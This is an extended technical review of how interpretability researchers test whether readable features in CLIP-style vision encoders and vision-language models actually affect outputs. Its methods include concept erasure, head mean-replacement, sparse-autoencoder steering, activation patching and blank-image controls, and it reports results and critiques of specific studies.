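|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dogs | -0.15 | -0.05 |

Photographs and drawings now both average 0. But among cats alone, the first number separates the two media perfectly, which it couldn't do before the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers a stricter condition that applies within each class. SPLINCE, another method it discusses, preserves the covariance between the features and the task label. Whichever method one uses, it makes sense to train new probes on the edited features, including nonlinear probes and separate probes for each class. The probes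 should be trained after the features are scaled back to length 1, because scaling can bring back a small difference between the averages.

After removing a concept, researchers can test whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They removed properties such as part of speech from its internal vectors and measured the effect on its predictions. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

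### Replacing attention heads with their averages

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, edited the outputs of CLIP's attention heads. Each layer of a vision transformer has several heads, which collect information from the patches and add it to the class token. Later layers add to this total without overwriting it, so CLIP's image embedding, before scaling to length 1, is a sum

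$$z = \sum_{l,h} c^{\,l,h} + \text{other terms}$$

with one term for head $h$ of layer $l$. Mean replacement removes a head by substituting the average of its term over many images. This preserves whatever is the same for every picture. In the cats-and-dogs example, setting the third number to zero would alter every vector, although that number carries no information about the image. Replacing it with its average, 0.424, changes nothing.

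The researchers first identified which terms matter. In a ViT-L/14, replacing the terms of all the MLPs (the other main component of each layer) lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. They then searched 3,498 sentences for those whose text vectors best explained the variation in each head's output. Some heads had clear themes, such as colour, counting or location. One location head matched "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior".

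If CLIP uses backgrounds to classify birds, removing the location heads should help with birds in unusual places. The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, with these results for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| Heads replaced | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
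| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

For ViT-L/14, replacing the location heads gained 25.2 points, while replacing random heads gained up to 10.0. Choosing location heads therefore gained about 15 points more than the best of five random choices, which is still a large advantage. This is consistent with Dai and Joshi's finding that blanking out the background helps CLIP recognise birds in unusual places.

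Gandelsman and colleagues changed only each head's direct contribution to the final sum. Each head's output also feeds into later layers, and they left that influence in place. They mention as a limitation that some heads may have a clear role only in combination with others.

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar result for ViT-B/32. It splits each embedding into 50 concepts and removes those related to backgrounds, which raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. The paper also tests embeddings rebuilt from all 50 concepts, a useful comparison because rebuilding alone can change CLIP's answers.

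### Switching learned features on and off

A head can carry several kinds of information at once. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $n_j$ is a learned direction, $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training favours a small error with few active features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. On that view, an active feature shows only that something is readable. Switching off a set $S$ of features gives

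$$x' = x - \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,n_j$$

and setting one feature to strength $s$ gives $x' = x + (s - f_j(x))\,n_j$. The rest of the network then runs on $x'$.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 49,152 features each on every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They raised features to a value of 150 across the image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Of 12,000 features in the last layer, 1,322 strongly affected a small number of words. One of them moved almost all the probability to "dragon".

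In a sample of about 12,000 features and 192 neurons, a quarter of each, the features could steer CLIP towards about 550 words and the neurons towards about 50. The neurons therefore reached more words relative to their number. The researchers chose a value of 150 because higher values made no further difference. Because this setting is so extreme, the experiment shows only that CLIP can respond to a feature, not that the feature affects its answers on ordinary photographs.

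Switching features off is a better test of ordinary use. For Waterbirds, Joseph and colleagues compared images with and without the background in question, found the features that were more active with it, and removed them one layer at a time. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer, and six of the twelve layers showed no change. Those layers may still use backgrounds, because the researchers had picked feature sets that did well on both overall and worst-group accuracy. When they allowed accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy in layer 5 reached 36.6%, compared with 22.7% under the stricter rule.

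They got clearer results for typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" on a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. They added text to ImageNet pictures and found 495 last-layer features associated with the text. Switching these features off raised accuracy on three other collections of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points. This combination would be hard to explain if CLIP had not been using the features to read the text.

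### Masking regions of an image

One can also hide part of the picture. Painting over it with black or noise is easy, but the patch may itself confuse the model. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, avoid this by blocking the encoder's access to a region. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance, starts by running k-means on the patch embeddings of a single image. The clusters tend to correspond to parts of the scene, such as the animal or the grass. (A cluster plot of a dataset, by contrast, groups whole images.)

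Write $A(i,j)$ for the number that determines how much attention token $i$ pays to token $j$. To mask cluster $C_k$, the method sets

$$A(i,j) = -\infty \quad\text{for every patch } j \text{ in } C_k$$

in every layer and head. The softmax turns this into an attention weight of 0, so neither the class token nor any other patch can take information from the masked region. The importance of the cluster is the drop in similarity with a text vector $v$,

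$$\Delta s_k = \cos(z, v) - \cos(z_k, v)$$

where $z$ and $z_k$ are the image's embeddings before and after masking.

The researchers checked the resulting importance maps by replacing pixels with noise, starting with the most important, and tracking CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method.

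They then compared the maps for CLIP's errors with outlines of the objects. On ImageNet, the important regions lay mainly in the background for 9.1% of ViT-B/16's errors. CounterAnimals, a benchmark of animal photographs, has an easy set and a hard set that should test sensitivity to unusual backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong, but the background accounted for about the same share of errors in both (6.2% and 7.3%). Confusion between similar classes was much more common than background errors.

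Backgrounds mattered more when the researchers used an image editor to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings. The background accounted for 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors on these images, and for 33.9% when they also changed the size of the objects. Correct answers, which these figures leave out, can also depend on the background. For example, CLIP identified one water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, largely from the water around it.

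The similarity drop is an imperfect measure of what causes an error, because CLIP's choice depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose CLIP labels a picture of a dog on grass "croquet ball", with a score of 0.30 against 0.28 for "dog". Masking the grass might lower the scores to 0.25 and 0.22. The drop from 0.30 to 0.25 would make the grass look like a cause of the error, even though masking it increased the wrong label's lead from 0.02 to 0.03. Measuring the change in this lead would avoid the problem.

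### Copying activations between images

Activation patching replaces part of one run of a model with the same part of another run. Choose a source image and a target image that should get different answers, and run the model on both. Then run the target again, but at layer $l$ replace the vector of token $i$ with the one from the source:

$$\tilde h^{\,l}_{\text{target},\,i} = h^{\,l}_{\text{source},\,i}$$

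The other tokens keep their values, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, the copied vector affects the output at that point.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counts objects. The model was a ViT-B/32 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, not a CLIP model. Huang and Chang fine-tuned it to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles, which it eventually did without errors.

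In one experiment, the source image had two objects and the target had only one of them. Copying the patch of the missing object made the model answer "two", but only in early layers. The researchers then copied the patch of the object that appeared in both images. Its content was the same in both, so one might expect no effect. In the middle layers, however, this also changed the answer from one to two, and copying in the other direction changed it from two to one. The patch had evidently picked up some information about the rest of the image. These are the results beside those of the probes for the total count:

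| Vector | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches containing objects | Weakly readable; copying changes the answer | Over 90% readable; copying has no effect |
| Class token | Over 90% readable; copying has no effect | Readable; copying changes the answer |

Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images. They tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the patches to the class token, so a change to the class token there gets lost among later additions, whereas the transfer is over by the final layers.

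Part of the result follows from the architecture. After the last attention layer, no information passes from the patch tokens to the class token. Changing a patch token at that point therefore cannot affect an answer that depends only on the class token, even if a probe can read a lot from the patch token. Nor can it affect CLIP's matching step, which also uses only the class token, but it can affect a language model that receives the patch tokens.

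The weak probe results in the middle layers should be interpreted more cautiously, because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while patching only had to move the answer from one count to another. The probe also had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers. Still, the information in these patches seems imprecise. When the source had three objects and the target had one, copying the shared object's patch made the model answer "two" but never "three".

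### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

Two studies of language models without image encoders compare the features a probe uses with the features that affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual questions. A linear probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

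The researchers took the layer's 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w\cdot d_j$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_j$ the feature's. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. The researchers then removed different parts of the activation and counted how many answers flipped:

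| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high in both | 12.1% |
| The 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the shared features had nearly twice the effect of removing the probe's own top 16. It also took away less of the activation (5.7% of its length, against 13.9%), so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The gap was narrower when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, while an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

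Probes can still help to find the features that affect the model's answers. Changing 16 features chosen by both their alignment with the probe and their activity flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. Choosing features by the probe's weights alone would be a mistake. These results come mainly from one layer of one model. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", so the edit didn't make the model more truthful.

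Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper split for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing features that contributed only to the next token always changed it, while the probe's score stayed at 101.8. The first result is more informative, because removing features chosen for their effect on a token would be expected to change that token. The split was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features also changed 25% of the tokens.

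### Edits of equal size and realistic activations

Almost any large enough change will alter a model's answers, so every intervention needs a comparison with a random edit of the same size. Removing one random direction is usually too weak a control. In 768 dimensions, it typically shortens a vector of length 1 by a component of only about 0.04, whereas erasing the medium in the cats-and-dogs example removed a component of 0.9. A fairer control moves each vector in a random direction by the same distance as the real edit:

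$$u_{\text{control}} = u + \lVert u'-u\rVert\,r$$

where $r$ is a random vector of length 1. The 16 random features in Tiwari and colleagues' study match the others in number, but most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment, so removing them changes little. The comparison with the probe's top 16 is stronger evidence. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) likewise gives both of its steering methods for a vision encoder the same patches and the same budget for changes.

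An edit should also leave unrelated concepts alone. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, propose an erasure formula for this:

$$z' = z - C\,G^{+}\,(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C$$

The columns of $C$ are concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, and $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when $G$ is not invertible. The vector $t$ lists the dot product that the edited feature should have with each concept vector, which is 0 for the concepts to erase and the original value for the others. If the concept vectors are linearly independent, the edited feature has exactly these dot products.

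They also tried erasing concepts from embeddings rebuilt with SpLiCE. For the image classifier VGG19, rebuilding alone often changed the answer, and they dropped the method for that model. An easy way to catch this problem is to run the whole procedure without erasing anything.

Even a small edit can produce activations that no image would. In the cats-and-dogs example, the second number is always 0.9 for a photograph and -0.9 for a drawing, so setting it to 0 gives a vector that belongs to neither. This doesn't matter in the matching step, which only takes dot products, but a later layer could respond to such a vector in a way that is unrelated to how it processes normal images. Changing 0.9 to -0.9 avoids this problem because it gives the exact vector of a drawing.

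An advantage of activation patching is that each copied vector comes from a real image, although its combination with the target's other vectors may still be unusual. Joseph and colleagues suspect that extreme activations may explain why some of their features had little effect or spread probability over hundreds of words. Researchers can check whether an edited vector is unusual by measuring its distance from the nearest unedited vector and comparing this with the usual distance between neighbours.

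It also helps to check an edit's effect on individual inputs, not only the average. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes earlier findings that the effect of steering varies between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended. If an edit raises the score of "dog" for half of the images and lowers it for the rest, the average effect may be zero even though the model uses the feature for every image.

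### When erasing a concept changes nothing

A model may use a concept and still give the same answer when that concept is erased, because other concepts can support the same answer. Suppose fur and ears each add 0.2 to the lead of "cat" over "dog", and everything else subtracts 0.1, so the lead is 0.3. Erasing either fur or ears leaves a lead of 0.1, so the answer is still "cat", and someone who tested one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Erasing both reduces the lead to -0.1, and the answer changes to "dog".

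Recording the lead as well as the answer would reveal the problem here, because each erasure cuts the lead by two thirds. In a deeper layer, even the lead might stay the same. If a later layer's output depends only on whether at least one sign of a cat is present, removing one of two signs has no effect.

Canizales and colleagues address this by searching for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint erasure changes an answer, and the smallest sets that are enough to preserve it when all other concepts are erased. In one example with images of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the prediction. The photographs were less like "countryside" than average, so erasing that concept removed evidence that it was absent.

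Such searches need much more computation as the sets get larger. The 150 concepts that the researchers used for zero-shot CLIP form 11,175 pairs and more than 550,000 sets of three. Their exhaustive search therefore stopped at pairs, and their other algorithms explored only some of the larger sets. Testing so many sets also makes it easier to find one that changes an answer by chance, so the researchers split the images in two and checked whether the most common explanations in one half were also the most common in the other.

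## When a language model reads the vision encoder's features

In a generative vision-language model, the language model takes in hundreds of vectors for each picture and processes them, together with the question, through dozens of layers. It has no matching step like CLIP's. CLIP's trouble with binding colours to objects comes largely from that step, so it may not carry over to these models. Good clusters in CLIP's features also don't guarantee that these models will answer well.

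### From picture to answer

Write $x$ for the picture, $q$ for the question, $E$ for the vision encoder and $C$ for the connector. The patch tokens $H$, the connector's output $V$ and the probability of each possible next word $y$ are then

$$H = E(x),\qquad V = C(H),\qquad p(y\mid V, q)$$

The connector may merge neighbouring patches. In Qwen3-VL, it merges each 2-by-2 block of 16-pixel patches into one image token, according to *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026).

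Inside the language model, attention moves information from the image tokens to later positions, and the model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. A fact about the picture may therefore fail to affect the answer for several reasons. The encoder may not capture it, the connector may discard it, attention may not move it from the image tokens to the last position, or the model may not use it once it is there.

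Probes can narrow this down because all the language model's information about the picture passes through $H$ and then $V$. If a probe inside the language model recovers a fact that only the picture could have supplied, both the encoder and the connector must have preserved it. A probe on $H$ alone doesn't show whether the connector preserves the fact. If a linear probe on $V$ fails, the connector may still have preserved the fact but spread it over several tokens.

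### Which encoder, and which of its vectors

Most cluster plots and probes of CLIP use the standard models, which take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. None of the six generative models that Genpei Zhang studied in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* contains the standard ViT-L/14:

| Model | Vision encoder | Numbers per vector | Picture size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1,024 | 336 by 336 |
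| Idefics3-8B | SigLIP-SO400M | 1,152 | 364 by 364 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Its own vision transformer | 1,152 | Varies |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Their own vision transformers | 1,280 | Varies |

The LLaVA models come closest, but their encoder works at 336 pixels and divides a picture into 576 patches instead of 256. Genpei Zhang describes Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder as having SigLIP's architecture but being trained separately, while Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, lists it as SigLIP2. Both could be right if Qwen's developers started from SigLIP2 and trained it further. Either way, clusters in CLIP's features are only indirect evidence about Qwen3-VL-8B.

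On Genpei Zhang's blurred pictures, a probe on the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 detected the blur with 82% accuracy, slightly above the 72% to 79% for the models' own encoders. With only 83 pictures, differences of this size could be noise. Even the two LLaVA models, which have the same type of encoder, scored 72% and 79%. Standard CLIP seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the models' own encoders when detecting blur, but this result provides little evidence about finer information.

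All these probes also used one pooled vector per picture. Pooling can discard information about where something is, and a probe on a pooled vector can't show whether the patch tokens still contain that information.

### A blur that leaves the answer unchanged

To find pictures whose details don't affect the answer, Genpei Zhang used one program to locate the object named in the question and another to trace its outline, then blurred that region. If $x_\sigma$ is the blurred picture, the visual sensitivity index is

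$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,q)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_\sigma,q)\big)$$

The index is 0 if the blur leaves the next-word probabilities unchanged. Between 40% and 97% of cases scored below 0.05, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models' predictions still depended on the pictures to some extent. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL, only 6% of 200 cases stayed below 0.05, compared with 41.5% for the local blur.

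The model can be right even when its sensitivity score is low. If a picture contains no spoon, the right answer to "Is there a spoon?" is "no" both before and after the blur. On POPE, a benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of cases wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual properties, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive.

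Zhang measures the gap between encoder and output by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71 for the six models. This overstates the gap because the two numbers have different baselines. A probe that guesses is right half the time, and a model that ignores the blur changes none of its answers, so together they would give a gap of 0.5.

Zhang concludes that the information is in the encoder but doesn't reach the output. However, the probes detect only the blur, not what the question is about. The experiment also measures nothing between the encoder and the output, so it can't distinguish a loss in the connector from one in the language model. Zhang acknowledges that it doesn't show where in the language model a loss would occur.

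### Across the connector

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them, for example what colour node A is or which way the arrow between A and B points. For each of 11 such properties, they trained linear probes on the vectors in every layer of the vision encoder and the language model.

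In a pilot, some probes scored almost perfectly by reporting whatever colour a patch contained, even if that colour wasn't node A's. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding diagrams without the node or arrow in question, for which the correct output was "absent". They also tested the probes on arrangements of nodes that didn't occur in training.

Probe accuracy was nearly the same in the encoder's last layer and at the language model's input, so the connector seems to preserve these properties in a form that probes can read. Accuracy at the image tokens hardly changed across the language model's layers. For most properties, accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the node or arrow, which suggests that attention moves the relevant information to those words.

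To test whether the model uses the readable vectors, Yoshida and colleagues replaced them. At every position where a probe beat guessing, they inserted the average vector over all pictures and positions. They compared the resulting accuracy with that after replacing the same number of randomly chosen positions. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Layer edited | Node shape | Arrows into node A | Arrow colour | Arrow direction |
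|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 14 | -46.7 | -24.0 | -4.8 | +0.2 |
| Encoder, layer 27 | -55.7 | -17.5 | -32.9 | -0.6 |
| Language model, layer 0 | -52.0 | -19.7 | -28.8 | -0.5 |
| Language model, layer 18 | -10.4 | -3.9 | -30.7 | +1.8 |
| Language model, layer 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | -0.2 |

In layer 35 of the language model, probes can still read node shape from the image tokens, but replacing those tokens no longer matters. By then, the model has presumably moved what it needs to later positions. The patch vectors in Huang and Chang's counting model behaved the same way in its final layers. The result was similar for flowcharts, where replacing the readable positions lowered the node colour score by 75.4 points in the encoder's last layer and by 0.1 points in layer 35 of the language model.

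The replacement removes everything at a position, not only the property the probe detects. Wiping out the patches around node A also removes its letter, so the model can't tell which node the question is about. The losses therefore show that the model needs these positions, but not that it uses the direction the probe found.

Arrow direction is the property that prompted the study, but the intervention can't test it. The model chose the right direction only 53.9% of the time, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The threshold for calling the direction readable is also low, since any accuracy above 50% counts. Yoshida and colleagues report the best position for each layer of the encoder, and with 200 test diagrams, the best of many guessing probes would often score several points above 50%. The option "absent" lowers the scores of guessing probes, because it is always wrong in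 the test diagrams. If the signal is real, it must have passed through the encoder and the connector, and the failure lies in the language model, but if it is only chance, the encoder may never have represented the direction in a usable form.

### Replacing the picture with a grey blank

Questions can give away their own answers. Someone who hears "Where is the lamp relative to the rug?" can guess "above" without looking, and so can a language model. A probe inside the language model may then read the answer from the words. The blank-image control tests for this by running the same questions with a plain grey picture and computing

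$$D = \text{accuracy with the real picture} - \text{accuracy with the blank}$$

A large positive $D$ means the picture helps. If $D$ is near 0, the picture makes no net difference to accuracy, though some answers may still change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. If accuracy is below chance with the real picture and at chance with the blank, the model uses the picture, but in a way that leads to wrong answers.

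Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, used this control on questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. In eight models, probes read the answer with over 70% accuracy for left and right, above and below, and front and back. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent, when the model had to choose between two opposite directions:

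| | Left or right | Above or below | Front or back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 84.9 | 94.1 | 77.2 |
| Real picture | 82.4 | 58.5 | 31.4 |
| Grey blank | 49.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Real picture, balanced | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| Grey blank, balanced | 50.7 | 70.3 | 46.3 |
| Picture from another question, balanced | 50.7 | 68.6 | 45.7 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two possible answers, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The last row uses a real picture that doesn't belong to the question, in case the grey blank has its effect only because it is unlike anything the model normally receives. The real picture has almost the same effect as the blank.

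The picture helps the model only with left and right. For above and below, its answers are as accurate without the picture, even though the probe does best on this pair. For front and back, the model does worse with the picture than without it.

Before running the control, Liao and colleagues had strengthened the vertical direction inside the model, which raised accuracy on above and below by 20.5 points, from 58.5% to 79%. With the grey blank in place of the picture, the same edit raised accuracy by 19.1 points. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the picture, although the edit had first seemed to unlock knowledge that the model had but didn't use.

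Liao and colleagues attribute the vertical answers to a habit of choosing "above", which the model did for 99% of the questions where "above" was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. But a fixed habit would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model's was 70%, so the questions themselves must contain clues, probably in the names of the objects. The same clues could account for much of the probe's 94%. Running the probe with the blank picture would show how much.

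It is therefore unclear where the model loses the vertical position, or whether the probe read it from the picture at all. The encoder and connector can pass on some vertical information, because the same model uses the picture on a simpler benchmark that tests whether one object is on or under another on a table.

The evidence is clearer for front and back. The picture pushes accuracy below chance, so depth information must survive the encoder and the connector and reach the output. The same model also judges depth correctly on two other benchmarks. Liao and colleagues suggest that it learned a different convention for "front" and "back" from the one the questions use. But replacing those words with "closer" and "farther" raised accuracy only from 28.1% to 32.7%, so the wording alone doesn't explain the reversal.

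The capable models among the 14 behaved in much the same way. Their answers about left and right depended on the picture, their answers about above and below mostly didn't, and their accuracy on front and back was at or below chance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, which have different vision encoders but the same underlying language model, behaved alike on all three. This suggests that the pattern comes from the language model, though they are only one pair and their training also differed in other ways.

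### Counts that contradict expectations

A question can also suggest a wrong answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures, one normal and one edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Across 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 normal pictures it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

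For each layer of the language model, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, to predict the count from the last position of the prompt. They then tested the probes on edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar count, using only intermediate layers whose probes were over 90% accurate on held-out examples. At least one of these probes gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. Searching many layers makes success by chance more likely, but the information that the ostrich has three legs can't come from the question. In most of the cases where a probe succeeded, the count probably passed through the encoder and the connector and was lost in the language model. When no probe succeeded, the results don't show where the count was lost.

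Training the 3B model on edited pictures raised its accuracy on the test cases from 11.6% to 65.2%. When Zhou and colleagues transferred only the trained language model layers into the original model, it also reached 65.2%. The original encoder and connector must therefore supply enough information to answer most of the test cases correctly, although the trained layers might partly detect that something looks unusual instead of counting.

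To find where the answer changes, the researchers copied the vector at the last position from the edited picture's run into the normal picture's run, one layer at a time. They measured the shift in the output score of the true count relative to that of the familiar one:

| Layer whose output they copied | Average shift |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.067 |
| 27 | 0.223 |
| Last | 0.301 |

Nearly all the increase in layer 27 came from its attention step. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the picture influences the answer only in late layers. But copying the last vector in the last layer reproduces the edited picture's entire output, so 0.301 is just the average difference between the two runs. After a copy in an earlier layer, the remaining layers can still take information from the normal picture's tokens and override the copied vector. The weak effect of early copies therefore doesn't show that the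 model ignores the count in those layers. Even the full shift of 0.301 seldom changed the answer, which is a more informative result.

Pang and colleagues found that probe and intervention results agreed more closely in a small model they built, which had a two-layer vision encoder and a two-layer language model. Its task was to count black stones on a Go board. They taught it to count characters in text up to 99 but stones only up to 49. They also trained a linear probe to detect whether an encoder vector represented a black stone.

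On boards with up to 49 stones, masking one to five of the vectors that the probe had identified lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked. Unlike the blur in Genpei Zhang's study, this masking removes the information needed for the answer and makes it possible to predict how the answer should change. The setup is unusually favourable because each stone fits exactly into one patch.

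The model's accuracy dropped to 0% with more than 49 stones, although adding up the probe's detections gave the correct total up to 120. The researchers did the adding, so this shows that each stone can be detected, not that the model represents the total. However, when the model judged whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items, it was right over 70% of the time for 50 to 99 items. The encoder is therefore very unlikely to have lost the quantity. The language model apparently receives it but can't turn it into a number word that it never learned to use with pictures.

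### Matching points in two pictures

If the encoder processes each picture separately, only the language model can compare two pictures. Zhaoning Zhang tested whether Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder does this by changing the first picture, and the encoder's output for the second stayed the same. In each question, the model had to match a location marked in the first picture to one of four locations in the second.

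When the pictures contained exact copies of meaningless squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right one 41% of the time. A linear probe on the vector at the prompt's last position got 64% right. Bias towards certain answer letters doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 21.3 points after correcting for it.

Zhang then edited the part of the last position's vector that lies in the probe's three-dimensional subspace. Removing this part, or making it two or four times as large, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which was within the range for edits of the same size in 20 random subspaces. The layer did respond to a different edit. Pushing its vector towards the output for a letter that the model hadn't chosen switched 2.8% to 3.8% of answers to that letter, compared with at most 0.4% for random directions. For squiggles, the information apparently reaches the last position in a form that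 the output doesn't use.

A model can use a comparison between pictures even when erasing the part that a probe reads has almost no effect. On photographs of the same scene, the model matched points with 77% accuracy, and removing the probe's subspace again changed almost nothing. Yet the model clearly relied on comparing the pictures, because accuracy fell by 32.2 points when Zhang spread the attention of 32 heads evenly over the first picture, which kept them from focusing on the matching place.

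The failure was different when the model had to match corresponding parts of different objects, such as the ears of two cats. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 43.8% of the time, and the probe on the last position did no better, at 43.3%. But a readout that compared the image tokens at the marked places scored 16.3 points higher than this probe. The image tokens contained information about the match that never reached the last position. The readout had an advantage because it was given the exact regions to compare, while the model had to find them.

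Training only the query and key weights of the 32 heads, which determine where the heads attend, raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. The encoder and connector stayed the same, so they must already have supplied enough information for the higher accuracy. Training randomly chosen heads in the same layers reached 67.7%, so the choice of heads mattered less than the training itself.

Of these studies, Zhaoning Zhang's locates the loss most precisely. It measures the image tokens, the last position and the answer, and it changes parts of the language model while leaving the encoder unchanged. With grey pictures, the probe on the last position scored at most 31.5%, against 25% for guessing, so the probe's results didn't come mainly from the text.

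### Chameleon-7B and BAGEL

How a model learned to handle pictures can also affect whether a readable direction matters to its output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models that process both text and pictures in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. One of them, Chameleon-7B, turns pictures into tokens from the same vocabulary as words. The researchers took the difference between its average text-token and picture-token vectors, and removed this direction from the model's internal vectors while it answered text-only questions.

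Removing the direction after layer 5 lowered accuracy on following instructions for moving through an imagined space by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. A probe along the same direction also peaked at layer 5, consistent with the intervention. Removing the direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model not trained on pictures, lowered accuracy on the spatial task by only 2.0 points. Training on pictures therefore seems to have given the direction its role in the spatial task.

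BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating pictures, both leading into the same language model. For the understanding route, a probe on the corresponding direction scored 73%, but removing the direction didn't selectively harm spatial tasks. For the generation route, removing the direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the logical controls.

The direction for the understanding route lies close to the one along which the model's vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.85, so it probably mixes spatial information with much other information. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 points on the controls, so this didn't isolate the spatial part. The 73% probe result therefore doesn't identify a direction that BAGEL specifically needs for spatial reasoning, though the model may use the information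 in a more distributed form. Because the questions contained no pictures, neither experiment can show whether an encoder, a connector or a language model loses visual information.
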